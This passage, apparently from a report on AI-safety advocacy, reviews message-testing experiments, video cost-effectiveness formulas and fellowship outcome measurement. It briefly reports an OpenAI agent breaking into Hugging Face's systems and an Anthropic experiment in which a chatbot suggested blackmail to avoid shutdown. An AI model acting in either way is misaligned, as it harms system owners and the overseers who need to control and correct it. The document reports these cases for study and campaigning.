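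Other researchers have measured whether an argument changes what people expect to happen, even if it wouldn't lead them to act. In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short texts, and estimated again. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

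One of the eleven texts was a control arguing that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Readers rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. So a campaigner who asks people whether a message is compelling learns little about whether it has made them more worried. The text that appealed to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, and many readers had started with a higher figure.

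Counterarguments also mattered. In the first round, when the pollsters printed replies beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy", but a message that persuades people only when nobody answers it will not last long in a public debate.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports larger changes among people who spent an hour on the subject. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event. They picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would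 cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded.

| Familiarity with the topic before the talk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

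The average estimate across all 89 people, including one who had heard nothing about the topic before, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the fifteen people who had known a little moved up by about 20 points on average, which is one step in the middle of the scale. The 4-point fall among the ten experts came from two people, and the other eight gave the same answer both times, so the fall doesn't support a claim about experts in general.

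The event had no control group of people who took the survey twice without hearing the talk. Some people change their answer whatever happens in between, and AI Impacts' readers did so in both directions. At Harvard, however, 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down, so the talk very probably had an effect. The size of that effect is harder to judge, because the audience answered the second survey right after an hour with a speaker whose opinion was obvious, and some may have wanted to agree with him even on an anonymous form. The speaker, Soares, was also an author of the study. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, when some people may have felt they had known less than they thought.

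The audience was unusual too. They had chosen to hear about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50% before Soares began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

### Why extinction ranks last and still persuades

Someone who raises her estimate of catastrophe from 50% to 70% may still say that she would write to her representative over losing her job rather than over extinction. Kestin and Soares would count her as persuaded, but in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues her answer would contribute to extinction's low score. The participants also differed, since the ranking test gave members of the general public a short message to judge, while the Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

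Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why the public resists messages about extinction: reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and people find it hard to relate to a danger that no one has experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. The argument about death also fits badly with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about existential risk raised belief in the danger. If reminders of death led most people to dismiss the danger, those headlines should have lowered belief in it.

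A simpler explanation is that people find extinction implausible. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential catastrophe as clearly less likely than immediate harms, though about equal in impact if it happened. Evidence that AI systems can escape control might make catastrophe seem more likely, but a more frightening description of it would not.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups held in the summer of 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women reacted to a script as they heard it. The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which the liberals found fairly convincing but the conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of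 the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

Engagious names no client, so readers cannot tell who paid for the work or why. The firm also does not say how many people took part, and it changed other lines of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not explain all of the improvement. Still, its finding that the executives' warnings were weak matches what AI Impacts found about appeals to experts. A larger experiment also supports using particular cases. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones, apparently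 because readers found them more vivid.

The Engagious script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the break-in, catastrophe and finally proposed laws. Organisers can therefore use several themes and mainly need to decide their order. In the first round, though, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Organisers who want only those policies could leave extinction out, but if they want supporters to notice when legislators drop the rules on losing control, they have to explain that danger at some point.

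Most of these tests also predate September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's warning about an AI apocalypse went viral. Fortune (2026) noted that when well-known safety researchers left OpenAI in May 2024, there was hardly any organised opposition to data centres, and much of the public saw the company's turmoil as an internal corporate matter. Majority opposition to data centres first appeared in February and March 2026. If that change in mood helped Coxon find an audience, the ranking from October 2025 may be out of date.

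### Turning an opinion into a signature

People who accept a message may still do nothing about it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read either no statement or a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. The statements did not cover extinction.

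Of the people given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The balanced statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 4 points but lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 points, so a campaigner who measured only opinions would have considered it a success.

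Across the whole experiment, about 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% did. The link came at the end of the survey and led to another site, which must have put some people off, but real campaigns have obstacles like that too. More than a quarter of Social Change Lab's participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the result depends heavily on how researchers ask.

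The effects of the statements also faded. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 people again a couple of months later, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences between those who had read different statements. The American presidential election and the fall of the German government happened in between, and either could have outweighed the effect of reading a few paragraphs.

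Fear does not seem necessary to interest people. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles on AI risk or joined a control group. Fear and hope were both associated with a higher stated likelihood of following up on the subject within six months. But these were again stated intentions, and the gap between 43% and 3% in the Change.org experiment shows how little such intentions can mean.

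### The objection that message testing is propaganda

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, objects to testing messages about AI's dangers. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he disagrees with them. He is concerned about organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He cites a large study by a British group, apparently Social Change Lab, and expects a flood of messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children now that the extinction message has failed.

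Ng thinks one-sided messages lead to bad laws. He gives the example of nuclear power, writing that oil companies spread fear of it for years and that the resulting restrictions led to millions of early deaths from the pollution of other energy sources. He therefore asks whether any campaign has a consistent, persuasive position or just promotes the worry most likely to sway the public at that moment.

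Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made a similar charge before him. According to Ben's Bites, a newsletter about AI, she criticised safety groups for tailoring messages to age, gender and politics. In their surveys, for instance, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

A message can be tested and still be true. Health services test vaccination leaflets on patients because an accurate leaflet is useless if nobody understands it. Supporters of AI test their messages too. *Persuasion with precision*, by the consultancy Teneo, describes trying several arguments in favour of AI on the British public, one of which raised support from 45% to 56%. People who fear extinction may also care about children's safety or unemployment, and they are not lying if they mention those first. The forum post gives roughly this answer, arguing that a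 parent who starts paying attention because of AI companions can go on to learn about the wider problem, and that a campaign needs informed supporters rather than angry ones.

Some of this research's advice is still open to Ng's criticism. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a news story about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They then recommend using such stories to make AI matter more to the public, "regardless of how common they may be". That comes close to telling campaigners to exploit the error the researchers have just described.

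The environment raises the same difficulty. It was the strongest theme in Britain, but Ng argues that the public already believes data centres do far more environmental damage than they do. Campaigners can use the theme honestly if they have looked at the evidence and disagree with him, but if they privately think he is right and use it because it scored 100, they are doing what he accuses them of.

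Ng's demand for consistency is a good rule for campaigners, whatever one thinks of his other views. A group that wants independent testing of AI models because it fears both the manipulation of children and the loss of human control can give parents, officials and donors the same speech. Trippenbach and colleagues were open in this way when they published their hope that rules prompted by everyday harms would later help prevent catastrophe. A group that talks to a town about its water supply and to donors about extinction breaks the rule if it would be embarrassed for either audience to hear the other speech.

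### Testing for accuracy as well as appeal

The most persuasive version of a message may also be the least accurate. The London School of Economics reported a study of chatbots and political views in which arguments packed with information were the most convincing and the least accurate. An organiser therefore needs to check accuracy separately, and it is cheapest to do this before paying for a survey.

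That check can start with a list of every factual claim in the message and its source. Someone who knows the subject and dislikes the campaign should then review the list. They would catch figures like the forum post's claim that Seismic found public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite Seismic's survey as evidence that this concern was holding steady at around 60%. The figures may come from differently worded questions, but a campaigner should find out before printing either.

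The test of appeal should randomly assign people to read either the message or a control text of similar length, such as AI Impacts' text about music, and then ask both groups the same questions about the risk. Asking people whether they have changed their minds is a poor substitute. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of reading, but anyone who has just read a warning can guess which answer the questioner would like.

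Such experiments need more people than most organisers expect. Suppose 45% of the control group say they would sign a petition, and the organiser hopes the message will add three percentage points, about the size of the petition effects that Battiston and colleagues found. Each group needs about 4,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A difference of ten points needs only about 390 in each. Real signatures are rarer, and detecting a rise from 3% to 4% takes about 5,300 people in each group. A small organisation can't afford samples that large. It would do better to compare messages that differ a great deal, or to send two versions of a real email to randomly chosen halves of its mailing list and count how many people in each half act on it.

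Readers can also draw a false conclusion from true sentences, so the survey should include questions with known answers. For a story about a suicide, one question could be how common such deaths are among teenagers who use chatbots. For the Hugging Face story, the questions could cover what the agent did and whether anyone was hurt. If people who read the message answer less accurately than the control group, the message has misled them.

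Confidence needs a similar check. At Harvard, people who had known only a little about AI risk became more confident in their estimates by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than twice the average rise. That is a large increase for one hour, given that specialists still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. An organiser could ask such listeners to state the best opposing argument, and should worry if they can't.

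The organiser should then show some participants the strongest reply an opponent is likely to make, and question everyone again a month or two later. Before seeing any results, the organiser should write down how much misunderstanding would rule a message out, because a misleading message will be hard to give up once it has brought in the most signatures.

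## Running videos, courses and fellowships, and measuring what they achieve

A campaign with an accurate, well-tested message still has to pay people to deliver it. A donor with $150,000 could fund one polished YouTube video or a few places on a research fellowship, and would then have a view count or a list of graduates. Neither measures the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money.

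### What a dollar of video buys

Video is the easiest kind of outreach to count, because YouTube publishes the number of views. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, used those numbers to propose a unit for comparing channels. They took the idea from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its estimates of how much good a dollar does in global health. Their formula is:

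Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Length is in minutes, and they assumed that people watched 33% of a video unless the creator sent better data. The other terms are less obvious:

- Qa is the importance of the average viewer. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and an audience consisting only of the American president might count as a billion. Most channels should fall between 1 and 10.
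- Qf is fidelity, or how well the video conveys something worth knowing. The standard is the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. If an evaluator would trade four minutes of some video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is ¼.
- Qm is how well the message fits the evaluator's own aims, from 1 for the message they most want people to hear to −1 for its opposite.
- Cost includes the creators' time at a market salary, even if they worked unpaid, minus any income from advertising and sponsors.

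One reader tried the method on *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence, which had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the film earned 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. It won a $20,000 prize, and treating the prize as the cost gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. A donor who sets Qa at 4, Qf at 0.5 and Qm at 1 would double that to 456. Another donor who would rather viewers heard about careers might keep the same Qa and Qf but set Qm at 0.25, which gives 114. The cost is also a guess, since the prize may not have covered Shepherd's time.

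Drew Spartz's AI Species and the podcast The Cognitive Revolution were among the top channels in Abramovitch and Chen's ranking. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, and videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or short clips. Rational Animations came eighth, mainly because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined.

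For comparison, a donor who paid people the world's average income to watch videos would get 10 minutes per dollar, and one who paid YouTube to promote a video would get about 8. The channels look far better, but partly because Abramovitch and Chen did not apply the quality factors to these two alternatives.

The Cognitive Revolution ranks high in large part because the formula subtracts income from cost. The podcast cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000, so the formula divides its minutes by $250,000. If sponsors had paid $700,000, its score would have been five times higher with the same audience. A donor can't buy more minutes at the net price, and a podcast that nearly pays for itself may not need donations.

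Michael Dickens, another reader, ranked the channels again by views per dollar, on the grounds that someone's hundredth minute of AI safety content probably matters much less than their first. He also combined views and minutes into one score by taking their geometric mean:

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
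| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi, the activist who fasted outside Google DeepMind, ranks first by views and fifth on the combined score. Even the fifth place is based on bad data, because Abramovitch estimated that the clips earned 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, while the figure from Trazzi's own records was 160. Trazzi also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for its whole channel, and that the podcast alone had about 1 million. Miles replied that the estimate of his cost-effectiveness was at least 12 times too low, because it left out his videos for the channel Computerphile and assumed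 $1 million of funding when he had received about $300,000. Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about method, since the $1 million was meant to include the value of his unpaid time.

The quality factors are even less certain. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' audience a weight of 4, largely because everyone he asked to name an AI safety YouTuber mentioned Miles first. He had asked about 50 people, nearly all at a venue and a regular social event in San Francisco that are popular with people in the field. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles. The answers are decent evidence that he recruits researchers, but poor evidence about a campaign aimed at voters.

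Advertising revenue is an outside measure of what a minute of viewing is worth. Spartz earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so the video that was four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. Short clips earn 10 to 100 times less per view than long videos. This supports Dickens's doubts about counting every minute equally, but it also suggests that ranking by views alone overstates TikTok's value.

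80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has published better data on its channel, AI in Context. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* gave these results, with staff time included in the cost:

| Video | Views | Hours watched | Cost per hour watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the *AI 2027* scenario | 8.9 million | 1.4 million | $0.11 |
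| On the "MechaHitler" incident | 2.7 million | 419,000 | $0.39 |

The first video works out at about 545 viewer-minutes per dollar. Its success surprised the staff, who had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The second was also a hit, but at about 154 viewer-minutes per dollar, each hour of viewing cost more than three times as much. Funders who judge a channel by its best video will probably overestimate how well the next one will do.

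Cost per hour is a poor guide to choosing between different kinds of work. A reader of 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 divided the organisation's total spending in 2024 by the hours people had spent with it and got $18 an hour, 160 times the hourly cost of the first video. But the organisation also gives individual career advice, and an hour of that may well be worth more than 160 hours of YouTube.

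### Counting actions instead of attention

Abramovitch said in the discussion that he ultimately wanted to buy career changes, protests and letters to governments. Trazzi (2025) replied in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that Abramovitch should then measure those directly. He gave the example of Siliconversations, a small channel that published a video in May 2025 urging viewers to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, which at the same rate would have produced 35,000 emails. People at both organisations said it produced far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video.

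Trazzi thinks the difference came from the request. The whole Siliconversations video was about sending the email, whereas most videos explain AI risk and leave a link in the description. He therefore proposed replacing minutes with actions:

Quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful requests per view × Qn × Qo

Qn is higher for neglected kinds of video, and Qo is higher for original ones. Trazzi argues that someone who has watched four videos about the same scenario will learn more from a new story than from a fifth video about that scenario.

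This formula gives zero to any video without a call to action, including one that starts a student on the way to a research career. Trazzi concedes that such a change can take years and several videos, and suggests comparing only videos with the same purpose. Emails are also easy to send, and a legislator may ignore 2,000 that use the same template. Still, actions are harder to inflate than views, which creators can buy through advertising. Trazzi suggests checking the ratio of likes to views, since a podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes probably got most of its audience through advertising.

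Surveys can measure some of what happens between watching and acting, as in the persuasion experiments of the previous section, but organisers have to be careful about scaling up the results. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI in the press, told Abramovitch and Chen that 22% of the people it surveyed had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. The group then used circulation figures to estimate that it had persuaded 1.8 million people. Survey participants read an article because they are asked to, but many newspaper readers never open it, so the estimate is probably much too high.

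### Hiring creators and training new ones

An organisation without an audience can pay to reach another channel's viewers. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and early 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with another channel had 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. Comparing these deals with other outreach would also require knowing what they cost and how many viewers then took action.

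A sponsor doesn't control what the creator believes. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposite view seriously. His doubts may make him more credible to viewers who share them.

Creators also have strong reasons to chase views. Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Someone who saw only the new title could easily think an AI had killed a person. Abramovitch and Chen's formula would reflect this only if an evaluator later lowered the video's Qf.

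Projects can also run over budget. In *SB-1047 Documentary* (2025), a post-mortem on a film about California's vetoed safety bill, Trazzi reports that the film took 27 weeks and $157,000 instead of the planned 6 weeks and $55,000. A donor who had calculated the film's cost-effectiveness from the plan would have been wrong by a factor of almost three on cost alone.

The Frame Fellowship tries to increase the supply of creators. Its two founders are Chen, who helped devise the viewer-minute measure, and the author of *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026), which describes the first cohort. The fellowship chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco for eight weeks between January and March 2026, with mentors, studio space and money. The fellows had to devote 60% of the content they made in that time to AI's effects on society. They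 produced more than 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, and 60% of the fellows later got funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and BlueDot Impact.

Those figures show that the fellows were busy for eight weeks, but not how much the fellowship added. Some fellows already had audiences and an interest in AI, so part of the 7 million views would have come anyway. The follow-on contracts show that other safety organisations liked the fellows' work, but they aren't evidence that the public changed its mind. The founder's first lesson was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", meaning more videos and faster feedback. That is sensible advice for new creators, who can't control which video becomes popular, but funders eventually have to look at outcomes.

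The Frame Fellowship's second cohort had 14 fellows and a ten-week programme from September to November 2026. Several would work with a safety organisation such as the Center for AI Safety, according to *Meet the Fellows*. One selection criterion was how much an applicant would benefit from taking part, which can favour a promising newcomer over a star who would succeed without the fellowship.

### How courses, student groups and fellowships work

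Field-building reaches far fewer people than video and requires much more of them. Many start in a university group, where students run weekly reading groups, invite speakers and organise retreats. Entry requirements are usually low. These groups rarely place anyone in a job, but their leaders point keen members towards courses and fellowships.

Courses have an application and a fixed curriculum. TARA, for example, is a 14-week technical course for people who can't move abroad or leave their jobs. Participants meet on Saturdays and work through the ARENA curriculum, a set of machine-learning exercises for future safety researchers. By early 2026, the course had accepted about 75 people in six Asia-Pacific cities, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*. Graduates of a course like this have code to show an employer, but most still need research experience before a safety team will hire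 them.

MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, provides that experience by pairing fellows with established researchers. It now runs three cohorts a year, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort had ten weeks, a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, with housing, meals and travel paid. They could work on technical research or policy and, for the first time, on biosecurity or founding organisations.

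About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written criteria. For technical applicants, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. The top 600 or so applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants each score 80 out of 100 for research, 60 for technical skill and 70 for soft skills. The one with directly relevant experience gets 71.5 overall, and the one from a distant field gets 55.5. The multiplier probably helps mentors find people who can start at once, but it makes entry harder for the unconventional applicants MATS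 says it wants.

Nina Panickssery's career shows the programme working as intended. She joined the summer 2023 cohort under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and published a paper on steering language models; the paper won an award at a leading conference. Anthropic then hired her, and she has since mentored new fellows, according to MATS. Programmes advertise graduates like her, so judging a programme requires knowing what happened to everyone else.

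### What alumni surveys can show

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it had trained 446 fellows and said that about 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. About 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field.

MATS's most recent detailed survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 replies. MATS breaks down the answers of 106 people by cohort, and adding up the cohorts puts about 95% at AI safety organisations and about 81% at the leading AI companies. Those groups must overlap, perhaps because a safety researcher at Anthropic counts in both. MATS's own summary gives a lower figure for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. Neither the 95% nor the 81% figure is reliable as a placement rate. Whether a graduate who joins an AI company counts as a success is a separate question about mission drift.

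The survey is more useful on what alumni think they gained. Better research or technical skills came up 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. These counts don't support MATS's summary, which puts connections and credentials ahead of skills.

If MATS sent the survey to roughly the 446 fellows it later counted, only about 28% replied. People with good news are more likely to answer, so a low response rate can make a programme look more successful than it is. This effect can be calculated more exactly for an earlier survey, from 2024, which got 72 replies. MATS gives that as 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, so there were about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied, 56 (78%) were working on alignment, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend.

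Nothing is known about the other 85. The true share could be anywhere from 36% (56 out of 157), if none of them worked on alignment, to 90% (141 out of 157), if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but any share in between is consistent with the survey. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to work on alignment as those who replied, the true share was about 57%.

The gap between the extremes always equals the share of people who didn't reply, here 54 percentage points, so a larger programme with the same response rate would have the same gap. MATS could have narrowed it by looking up the missing alumni's public profiles, or by choosing 20 of them at random and phoning until they answered.

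The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment. Another 29% were doing research independently, which can mean anything from a funded project to unpaid work between jobs. If only jobs and internships count, the possible range for all alumni falls to between 22% and 76%.

Even a perfect response rate would not show how many alumni would have done the same work without MATS. When the survey asked, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. This figure is weak evidence because it includes "possibly" answers and because grateful graduates are poor judges of what they would have done without the program. Specific answers are better evidence. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Another said that MATS had probably pushed them into technical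 research and that they weren't sure this was a good thing.

### Which skills employers lack

A programme can train people well and still add little if nobody can take them on. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the main shortage was senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations with money to hire still turn away promising people. These organisations prefer candidates who need little help, and they give more weight to a reference from a researcher they know than to a degree or a publication.

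Employers also found these abilities scarce:

- Research taste, which means choosing promising questions and knowing when to drop one, without constant guidance.
- Experience of working on large, shared codebases, which people rarely get from a short research project.
- For policy jobs, direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agency does what or how a bill becomes law.
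- Clear writing and speaking for people outside the field, again mostly in policy.

The interviewees expected AI to make the shortage of experience worse. Senior engineers notice when an AI system writes bad code, while juniors often accept it. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out other people's plans. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. These impressions come from a small number of conversations, and fewer of them concerned policy. MATS has not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report predicted demand.

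The shortage of mentors changes how a programme should count its graduates. Suppose safety teams can take on 50 juniors this year and already have 200 good applicants. Another 100 graduates would change who gets hired, but not how many. The programme would then add only the difference in quality between its graduates and the applicants they displaced. Training a few mid-career people to supervise could add more, because each new supervisor lets teams take on more juniors.

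The employers disagreed about how long a programme should last. Some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. The second group values fellowships mostly for finding good people, which a programme can do without teaching them much.

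### Counting research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety tried to put very different programmes on one scale. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with malicious inputs). For each participant, the model adds up a whole career:

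Research years = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence expresses other jobs as a number of scientists. A professor counts as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. The integral runs over the 60 years after the programme starts. The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

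In the Center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme gives each of 100 researchers a 1% chance of working on a relevant topic for the next 60 years. Without it, none of them would do so. The benefit is 100 × 60 × 0.01 = 60 research years, or 600 per million dollars.

The full model gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
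| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a talented scientist to study trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student to study trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

By this estimate, money spent on a party does about 170 times as much good as money spent on a scientist. The result depends on the assumption that attendees would shift their research very slightly towards safety for many years. Even a tiny shift adds up to a large benefit across many people and long careers, but if there was no shift, the benefit was zero. The Center counted roughly everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. It asked practitioners to guess how people's research would change, and admitted that this was "not a robust method" for such an important number.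 It recommended that future evaluations compare researchers' records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

The 60-year horizon matters just as much. Someone who thinks AI will take over most research within three years should count only those three, which cuts the simple example from 600 research years per million dollars to 30. A prize that produces useful work this month would then look better compared with an event that might influence someone's career. The Center offered its model as a starting point for discussion, and the model is mainly useful because funders have to write down assumptions like these to use it.

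Later attempts have been narrower. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which the blogger Scott Alexander ran in 2024, asked people to compare the value of different outputs, such as a trained researcher or a piece of policy work. One reader's analysis found that people who valued one kind of policy work tended to value other policy work too, and the same held for outreach and technical research. An exchange rate taken from such a survey therefore depends on who answers it. In 2025, Abramovitch and Chen measured videos in viewer-minutes, a method they hope to extend to training, policy and research. In 2026, MATS began comparing its selection process with what fellows later did, which could at least show whether it chooses the right people.

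### Records that would show a counterfactual effect

Most programmes already have records of their best comparison group, the applicants they narrowly rejected. In summer 2026, about 480 people reached the last stage of MATS's selection and got no offer. Those who only just missed out resemble those who only just got in, so comparing their later careers would show much more about the programme's effect than a survey of graduates. Staff would need to keep every finalist's score and rank, and ask everyone who applies for permission to follow up.

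Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed out can greatly change the estimated cost per added researcher. Suppose a place costs $50,000 and 70% of fellows work in AI safety a year later. Dividing the cost by 70% gives about $71,000 per researcher. If 50% of the people who just missed out also work in AI safety, the programme has added only 20 researchers for every 100 places, at $250,000 each.

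Drawing lots for the last few places would be better still, because only chance would separate the people admitted from those turned away. Detecting the difference between 70% and 50% takes about 93 people in each group, by the same statistical standards used for testing a message. MATS could reach that number in two years by drawing lots for 16 places in each cohort. Some applicants who lost the draw would reapply and get in later, so staff would have to record that too.

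A programme of any size could keep the following:

- Each applicant's plan if rejected, written before the decision. A fellow who already had an offer from a safety team gained less than one who would have stayed in advertising.
- What every finalist is doing 6, 12 and 24 months later, from public profiles where possible. Staff should write down what counts as AI safety work before they look.
- The response rate for every survey, with the lowest and highest results that the missing people could produce.
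- The employer's account of what would have happened to the job otherwise. If another good candidate would have taken it, the programme changed less than its placement figures suggest.
- The full cost of one more participant, including staff and mentors' time. A reader of Alexander's survey put an extra MATS place at $20,000 to $25,000, but the stipend and computing budget for autumn 2026 alone come to about $30,000.
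- Cases where the programme did harm, for example by taking someone away from more useful work or putting them off the field.

Staff running a video programme should give each video its own link, so that they can count the people who sign up or send an email after watching it, and should log any money spent on promotion. A creator fellowship should save several months of each finalist's viewing figures from before the programme and compare the fellows with the runners-up. With only 14 fellows, a single hit could dominate the average, so the typical fellow's growth is a safer measure than total views.

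## Dividing strategy, technical, policy and outreach work within one community

Graduates of courses and fellowships go on to very different jobs. One runs experiments on language models, another drafts amendments to a bill, and another books speakers for a rally. They still depend on each other, and each can make the others' work harder.

### What each kind of work needs from the others

Suppose a group wants a law requiring an outside test before a company releases an AI model. A strategist first has to decide which danger the test should look for, since a test for rude answers would not detect a model that evades human control. A technical researcher then builds a test that a second team can repeat with the same result. A policy analyst writes the rules for who runs it and what happens to a company whose model fails. Organisers look for voters in the districts of the legislators who are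 blocking the bill.

If one of these jobs is missing, the others lose much of their value. Companies could satisfy a law by filling in forms if there were no reliable test, and without a law they could read the test results and release the model anyway. Without either, marchers can only ask a legislator to do something about AI, and the legislator may choose something useless.

Field-builders supply the people for all of this work, but recruiting can also take people away from it. The LessWrong post *Why field builders need more skin in the game* describes the tempting argument that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact, but if everyone acted on it, nobody would be left to do the research.

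### What seventeen experts thought had gone wrong

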